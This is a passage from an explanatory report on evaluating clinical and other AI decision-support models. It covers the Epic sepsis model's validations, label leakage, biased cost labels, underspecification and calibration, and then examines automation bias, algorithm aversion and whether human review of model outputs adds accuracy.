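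| | Ward where 10% have the condition | Ward where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

Almost half the alerts are correct on the first ward, compared with about one in seven on the second. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 8:9 on the first ward and from 1:49 to 8:49 on the second. With the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 98.2% on the second ward to match the 47% of alerts that are correct on the first. The absence of an alert is more reassuring where the condition is rarer, because only about 0.5% of unflagged patients on the second ward have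 it, compared with 2.4% on the first.

Public bodies face the same problem when they test a model on cases that staff have already selected. If one in ten suspicious benefit claims is fraudulent, an office that tests a model on those claims may find its alerts useful. If the office then uses the model to screen all claims, of which one in fifty is fraudulent, most alerts will concern honest people.

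The example holds sensitivity and specificity constant to show the effect of prevalence. In practice, they often change too, because a new place may have milder cases or patients with other illnesses that resemble the condition. A user therefore needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that will trigger alerts, as well as the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends the same for clinical use.

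### The Epic model outside the developer's tests

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers published a test of it. Epic had built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

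The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%. It correctly flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time and might therefore have gained most from an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company's reply that the researchers had not taken into account the tuning required before deployment. Epic said the threshold was relatively low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula and inputs.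 In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic told Jercich that the 183 patients were a benefit of the model, since doctors might otherwise have missed them.

A hospital can set the threshold to get fewer false alarms or fewer missed cases, and the right balance depends on who will answer the alerts. But raising the threshold would not have found any of the 1,709 patients the model missed, and no choice of threshold changes the AUROC. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, about 38 for each of the 183 patients it correctly warned about, and the value of those warnings also depends on the work needed to find them.

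Besides the change of hospital, different definitions of sepsis contributed to the gap between 0.63 and the company's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas his team used a definition closer to the one used by federal health agencies. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Because the definitions differed, the 2021 result alone can't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to new patients.

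The 2026 comparison separates these causes better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions of the model on the same patients at four health systems, using one definition of sepsis. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the place of use made a large difference even with the same definition. The second version did better at every site and every threshold. It tended to do best where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, and worse at specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and often developed sepsis later in their stay. The comparison matters in practice because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic.

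A test set can also differ from the patients a model is used on, even within one hospital group. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on earlier records from Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, then tested it on 198,494 encounters there, with the scores hidden from clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters, but 68.1% of them were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Some of the model's higher overall score came from separating very sick people from people who could safely leave, which a ward team doesn't need help with.

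### Labels that measure something else

Labels can cause errors that no held-out test will reveal, because the test uses the same labels as training. According to Singh, the developers of the first version of Epic's model set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. But clinicians miss some cases, and a warning about cases they have already noticed adds little.

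In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from such late predictions. They examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier in steps. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that staff had begun to suspect sepsis.

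| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff had acted, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, and a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the study. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so the late predictions had a large effect on the usual test result. Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's input data encode clinicians' suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Researchers call it label leakage when information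 about the answer enters the inputs. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data about each patient, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

The second version seems to depend less on staff having acted, since its AUROC fell only slightly in a similar check by Wong and colleagues. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, at least for the definition the model was trained on. But when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate order is often an early sign that a doctor is worried, so the model may still depend partly on staff having acted.

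Even without leakage, researchers have to choose what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same encounters and found 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. The definition with the fewest cases, which US hospitals use in quality reporting, gave the highest AUROC, 0.94. At a threshold chosen by the same method, however, its positive predictive value was 6.8%, compared with 11.4% for the broader definition used in training. A hospital could therefore accurately report the higher AUROC without its nurses receiving fewer alerts.

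A label can also be an accurate measure of the wrong quantity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted the cost of a patient's care, because insurers' records contain costs for everyone. Cost and illness are related, but because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

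The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital. They asked whether patients with the same score had the same health on average, whatever their race. In symbols, a score R is free of this bias if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E means the average and Y is the outcome of interest. When Y was the number of active chronic conditions, the two sides differed. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. With cost as Y, the model looked sound. According to slides about the study, SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, it predicted costs accurately for both groups. A larger held-out sample of costs would have confirmed that accuracy more precisely without exposing the error.

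Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. As a human check, the hospital also referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. A sick person with low past costs could fall below that level and miss both automatic selection and the doctor's review. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the team was working with the model's developer to address the problem, and that Obermeyer wanted manufacturers to audit their products before they affect patients. To find this kind of error, an audit needs a second measure of the outcome, such as the diagnoses and laboratory results used here.

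### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

Suppose a developer trains a model twice on the same data, changing only its random starting weights. The two models score equally well on the held-out cases, and the developer picks one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this choice can matter. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models with almost the same held-out performance.

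An equation such as x + y = 10 has the same problem. The pairs (3, 7) and (9, 1) both satisfy it, and nothing in the equation favours either, but they give different answers to a question about x alone. Training searches for a model f with a low average loss:

R(f) = average of loss(f(x), y) over cases like those in the training data

If many models have nearly the same R(f), the held-out score can't distinguish between them. One may rely on signs of disease and another on a feature that happened to accompany disease in those images. The process then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

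D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and by more than the smaller number of new-camera images could easily explain. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could receive misleading risk estimates from one copy and better estimates from the other, and could not have told from the standard test which copy to prefer.

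The effect was larger for a model that classifies everyday objects. Fifty copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Evidence from skin images was weaker. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions differed in accuracy within some skin types, but random variation could account for most of this, and the researchers treat the one clearer difference as exploratory.

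With underspecification, a sound model may already be among the possible results of training, but the usual test can't distinguish it from the others. This differs from a fault that the training data cause in every copy. As an example of such a fault, the paper cites a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the label, so training on those images favored models that used it. Better or more varied data could remove that advantage. Because of underspecification, a model that a hospital retrains may rely on different features even if its held-out score is unchanged, so earlier tests in unusual conditions may not apply to the new version.

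D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for behaviour that matters in use but that the ordinary test does not guarantee. A stratified test compares accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test changes the conditions, such as the camera. A contrastive test alters one feature of a case and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For a sepsis model, a tester could change a patient's recorded ward while keeping the physiology the same. These tests turn part of the implied specification into explicit requirements that the hospital can verify.

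### Scores that look like probabilities

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If it is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to have the condition. If software halves every predicted risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk appears to have a 20% risk. A doctor deciding on treatment would then weigh the dangers of a drug against half the patient's actual risk.

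Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity in their data was 9, and 11.4% of the patients who reached it had sepsis. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, and the thresholds ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Each site had fitted the model to its own records, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss many more cases.

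One summary of calibration is the calibration error. An evaluator sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |observed rateₖ − predicted riskₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of patients in group k and N is the total. For example, if 900 patients have a predicted risk of 2% and 1% of them have sepsis, while 100 have a predicted risk of 50% and 20% of them have it, the error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. The error looks small because most patients are at low risk and their predictions are off by only 1 percentage point, but the model overstates the risk by 30 percentage points for the patients who trigger alerts.

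Dutta and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.05 to 0.07 for Epic's second version, with the lowest error for the definition used in training. They correctly interpret this as better agreement than under the other definitions. But only 2.9% of encounters met the training definition, so an average gap of five percentage points is larger than the average risk. A hospital that wants to display probabilities would have to recalibrate the scores by mapping each one to the rate observed in its own patients. It would also need to repeat this when the rate changes, and monitoring the inputs alone may not detect that change.

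### When the assessment is a text

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. In a decision cycle, such a model might summarise a patient's notes for a doctor or draft an assessment from several hundred intelligence reports. The faults described so far can still occur, but testing is harder because the output is text rather than a number that an evaluator can compare with a label.

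Suppose a patient's notes record a white cell count of 16, an allergy to penicillin and a first dose of antibiotic at 2 p.m. Two accurate summaries of these notes may share few words, so counting the words a summary shares with a reference summary would penalise good ones. The evaluator has to split the summary into separate statements, check each against the notes, and look for important facts that are missing. Leaving out the allergy could be dangerous, while leaving out what the patient ate for breakfast would usually be harmless. Someone has to decide which omissions count, and that decision becomes part of the specification, even though two clinicians may disagree about it.

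As with sepsis alerts, the error rate depends on what is counted. With an assumed 2% of statements false, a model is 98% accurate per statement. If errors occur independently, however, a summary of 25 statements has a 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, chance of containing at least one false statement. The share of faulty summaries would be lower if errors cluster in a few difficult cases. A test report therefore needs to give the error rates per statement and per summary, and to separate trivial errors from those that could change a decision. A hospital would have to measure the actual rates for its own model and type of document, because accuracy on short, tidy notes does not reliably predict accuracy on a long record with contradictory entries.

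False statements are also hard to notice. Training favours plausible text, and a sentence that gives the antibiotic time as 4 p.m. is as fluent as one that gives the correct time. Range and format checks will accept both. Words such as "probably" don't solve the problem unless a calibration test has shown that the statements the model marks that way are right about as often as the word suggests. To run that test, the evaluator must first decide what frequency "probably" stands for.

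D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of BERT, an early language model, can score about equally on a standard test and still behave differently, a problem called underspecification. They trained five copies on the same text and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the random starting points. On the standard test, the 100 resulting models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured whether the models associated occupations with men or women in line with US employment figures. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. BERT, with 340 million parameters, is far smaller than current language models, and these figures can't predict the error rates of newer systems.

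Official guidance for such systems is at an early stage. The Department of Defense guidebook mainly covers models that classify or predict, and leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to later editions. A military test team can use the guidebook to assess a model that finds vehicles in satellite images, but will get less help from it in assessing a model that writes a paragraph about what the vehicles are doing.

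Many systems add references to their text so that readers can check it. A reference helps only if the source exists, contains the claim and applies to the present case. A summary might list a patient as tolerating penicillin and link to a real note, but the note may record only that a doctor asked about allergies, or it may predate the patient's first reaction to the drug. Software can confirm that a link opens and that a quotation matches its source, but someone usually has to read the source to decide whether it supports the claim. If a doctor does this for every statement, using the summary may take as long as reading the original notes.

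## Deciding: how people judge, accept and overrule the model's output

When a sepsis alert appears for a patient on a surgical ward, the doctor who receives it can order treatment, examine the patient first or dismiss the alert. She is also the person who should notice if the alert is wrong. To do that, she needs a view of the patient, formed without the model, to compare with its output. She also needs evidence she can inspect, such as the readings behind the score and when staff took them. Finally, she needs to know the model's weaknesses. For example, if she knows that a score tends to run low when laboratory results are old, as BEACON's did in Bern, then a low score beside a day-old blood count is a reason to order a new test.

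A screen that shows only a number provides none of these things. The doctor may have them anyway if she has spent the day with the patient, but many people who approve a model's output have had no similar contact with the case.

### A person who arrives only at the decision

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People usually build it by watching a situation develop. A nurse who has cared for a patient since morning knows that he was joking at noon and has now stopped answering questions, but a doctor who opens the record at 6 p.m. to deal with an alert may know neither.

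Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, describe the problem in terms of Boyd's loop. In many systems, the software observes and orients, and the person joins at the decision as a safety check. The person then has to work backwards from a recommendation without having gathered or interpreted the information behind it. They argue that an explanation doesn't fully fix this, because it also arrives after the stages the person missed.

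They tested a remedy in two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe on a trajectory proposed by an "AI Mission Computer". They studied six charts of the trajectory, recorded a decision, saw the computer's answer and then made a final decision. Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw the context (the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere), and some of this second group also had to answer a question about each item.

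In the first experiment, the computer was always right. Before seeing its answer, people without the context agreed with it in roughly 60% to 85% of scenarios, and people with the context in 80% to 95%. After seeing it, every group agreed about 90% of the time. A test with a faultless model would therefore not have distinguished people who understood the situation from people who just followed the advice.

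In the second experiment, the computer was right in only 60% of scenarios. As participants received more context, their final agreement with its wrong answers fell by a statistically significant amount, but those with the most context still accepted about 40% of the wrong answers. Final agreement with its right answers rose towards 100%. Using the context took more mental effort. Making participants rate each chart of the trajectory had no significant effect.

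The experiments' design favoured showing people the situation before the recommendation, because the computer failed in particular weather conditions and the situation shown included the weather. The participants were also novices with unlimited time. The results therefore support this remedy mainly when people can see the conditions that the model handles badly. An intelligence officer who receives an automatic notification from a platform such as MetaConstellation is in much the same position as the participants who saw only the charts.

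### Explanations and the cost of checking

Many developers explain a model's output to help the person making the decision. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. By "verify" they mean checking a single output.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If the software's output is only that the maze has a way through, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the output also includes a path, the person can trace it in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Tracing a valid path confirms that the maze can be solved, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't show that it can't, because there may be another way through.

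In most experiments, explanations list the inputs that most influenced the model, such as heart rate, lactate and age for a sepsis alert. The list may accurately describe how the model works and still leave the doctor unable to tell whether the patient has sepsis. Fok and Weld use highlighted text to show when an explanation lets people check an answer. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is favourable, because the rest of the review may be damning.

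Their table of published experiments covers 29 tasks. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of these. In 21 of those, including decisions about sepsis treatment, pretrial detention and lending, the experiment found no complementarity, meaning that person and model together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three, the pair did outperform both, but pairs also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The remaining five tasks, which involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, had explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed complementarity.

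The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. In all five successes, a person can also confirm the answer on the spot. Nobody can immediately confirm that a patient will develop sepsis tonight, and the outcome depends partly on chance. By this theory, explanations of risk scores should rarely produce complementarity.

Explanations may still help a doctor check part of the output. If the explanation shows that the score relies on a white cell count from yesterday morning, she can see that the input is out of date. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. They warn that such obvious signs are rare, and that a model can be right even when its stated reason is wrong. The doctor would then have to work out the answer herself, so the explanation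 would save no time.

### The arithmetic of accepting and overruling

Suppose a model makes a two-way choice, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis", and is right in 85% of cases. A doctor reviews every output. She accepts 95% of the right ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. Over 2,000 cases, the results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,700 | 300 |
| Doctor accepts the output | 1,615 right decisions | 210 wrong decisions |
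| Doctor overrules it | 85 wrong decisions | 90 right decisions |

Together, the doctor and the model are right in 1,705 of 2,000 cases, or 85.25%. The model alone would be right in 1,700, so reviewing all 2,000 cases adds five right decisions. The doctor overrules the model 175 times, correcting 90 wrong decisions and reversing 85 right ones. In a two-way choice, a reviewer improves on the model's accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are correct.

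In general,

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the share of right outputs that the person accepts, and c is the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects. With p at 0.85, each percentage point added to a raises joint accuracy by 0.85 points, and each point added to c raises it by only 0.15. Accepting right outputs therefore matters almost six times as much, point for point, because there are almost six times as many of them. If the doctor became more suspicious and accepted only 90% of right outputs, she would have to correct about 58% of the wrong ones, instead of 30%, to keep the same joint accuracy.

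But she has more room to improve at correcting errors. Accepting every right output would add 4.25 points, while correcting every wrong one would add 10.5. To gain much, she would have to catch more errors without rejecting more right outputs.

A more accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the model is right in 95% of cases and the doctor still corrects 30% of its wrong outputs and rejects 5% of its right ones, joint accuracy is 91.75%, 3.25 points worse than the model alone. To match the model while still rejecting 5% of right outputs, she would have to correct 95% of the wrong ones.

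The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they often aren't. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary blood test. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the most dangerous mistakes, so the hospital needs to count missed cases and false alarms separately.

The formula also shows why easy verification is valuable. If a person can always tell whether an output is right, she accepts every correct output and decides the other cases herself. Her joint accuracy is then p + (1 − p) × h, where h is her accuracy on those other cases. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that identifies only 10% of images correctly. With perfect verification, it would still raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, or from 50% to 55%.

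### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, as when a doctor treats a patient because of a false alert, and errors of omission, as when nobody examines a sick patient because no alert sounded.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

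| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced readers were right in fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Every group also made the opposite error, missing the correct category in about a fifth of cases where the suggestion was right. At these rates, an inexperienced reader of the 40 images would change about six of the 28 right suggestions to wrong answers and correct about two of the 12 wrong ones. That reader would get 62% of the images right and a very experienced reader about 71%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone.

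These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the system was simulated and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment also doesn't show how many images the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong category.

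The effect of experience differs between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Thirty such readings per group are too few to establish that experts are immune, and the mammography experiment found that they were affected too.

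Wrong advice may also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so some of them may have missed the contrary evidence rather than weighed it and deferred to the AI. Telling them to think critically about the output would not help much if they hadn't seen the tumour.

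Advice can also affect confidence without changing the decision. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. They gave several reasons for changing the category, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A doctor who becomes more confident this way may feel less need for a second opinion, even though she has found no new evidence in the image.

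Gupta (2026) describes experiments with general-purpose AI assistants in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in a student newspaper. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that people followed an assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and felt more confident in their answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would accept a faulty answer. If 50% of people accepted a wrong answer without the limit, for example, tripling the odds would raise that to 75%. Gupta's short summary does not describe the tasks or the participants, so the figures are weak evidence about how a trained doctor or intelligence analyst would behave.

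*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models' fluent, confident text could strengthen automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Researchers also have to separate automation bias from ordinary error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI, and only a comparison with unaided readings can show how many.

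*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a review of earlier experiments found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that as a model improves and makes fewer errors, reviewers may become less likely to catch those that remain.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. Two military cases show that rejecting correct output and relying on incorrect output can both be fatal. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that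 killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the Patriot accidents partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much people relied on advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

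People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, their likelihood of switching depended on their background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

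However, a person who switches after correct advice has usually corrected a mistake, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Many participants also lacked the independent judgment needed to check the advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Following advice from a tested system may be sensible for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart.

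For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against the visible features. After adjusting for AI background, practice accuracy and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice in these rounds 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

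The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also got more practice rounds right (77% compared with 52%) and took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The cadets were more likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues regard as well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, a tested adviser was right no more often than an untested one, so responding to the label could not improve a cadet's accuracy.

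The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates aversion, because the study counts any kept answer as a rejection and seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at the start, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as averse. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The analysis used 516, so it seems to have excluded very few of them. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

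Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether someone relied on advice appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows whichever party is more likely to be right, given what is known at the time. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the model recommends lending to both, the loan officer accepts both recommendations, and one applicant later defaults. By the first standard, the officer was right to accept one recommendation and wrong to accept the other, although the officer had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, which is fairer to the person, but it requires good estimates of how accurate the person and the model are on that kind of case, and many organisations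 don't have them.

### When the pair outperforms both of its members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, models and human-model pairs. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three. It uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, so that results measured on different scales can be compared.

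| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
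| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A hospital that compares its doctors with and without a model could therefore report an improvement even if the model alone would have done at least as well as the pair. For creating content, the pair's gain over the better of the two was not clearly different from zero, although it was significantly better than the loss for decisions.

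Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered a great deal to how well the pair did. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one research group that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. For every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

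Results varied widely around these averages, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. Some experiments tested doctors, while others tested students or online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The experiments also predate the current generation of language models. The finding about relative skill may still apply, but as models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where pairing the AI with a person tends to reduce accuracy.

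### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

To guard against automated errors, many rules require a person to review or approve the decision. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that such requirements can give false assurance, because people often can't do the checking the rules expect, but their presence makes a flawed model seem safe enough to use.

Much of the experimental evidence supports the first part of his argument. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors and change 5% of right answers to wrong ones add almost nothing to accuracy, and the less experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment caught even fewer errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a human reader and an AI will catch each other's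 errors. Fok and Weld similarly write that if an explanation makes people trust the model blindly, it is arguably naive to think that anyone is exercising meaningful oversight.

There is also evidence in favor of human oversight. People improved accuracy in the bird task, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the same on average when people were better than the AI. Laboratory tasks may also understate what a reviewer can contribute, because they often give the person and the model the same information, while a bedside nurse or a caseworker may know things that aren't in the record. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, in which case the useful question is whether people do better with the model than without it.

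These replies justify oversight where the reviewer has independent information or skill, but not a rule that requires only a person's approval. Gupta quotes the head of US Central Command as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That assurance doesn't cover how often the person will notice a wrong target. An organisation that relies on reviewers for safety should measure, on its own cases, how many wrong outputs they correct and how many right ones they make wrong. Reviewers who do well on this test may still do worse when they have too many cases.

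### What may help

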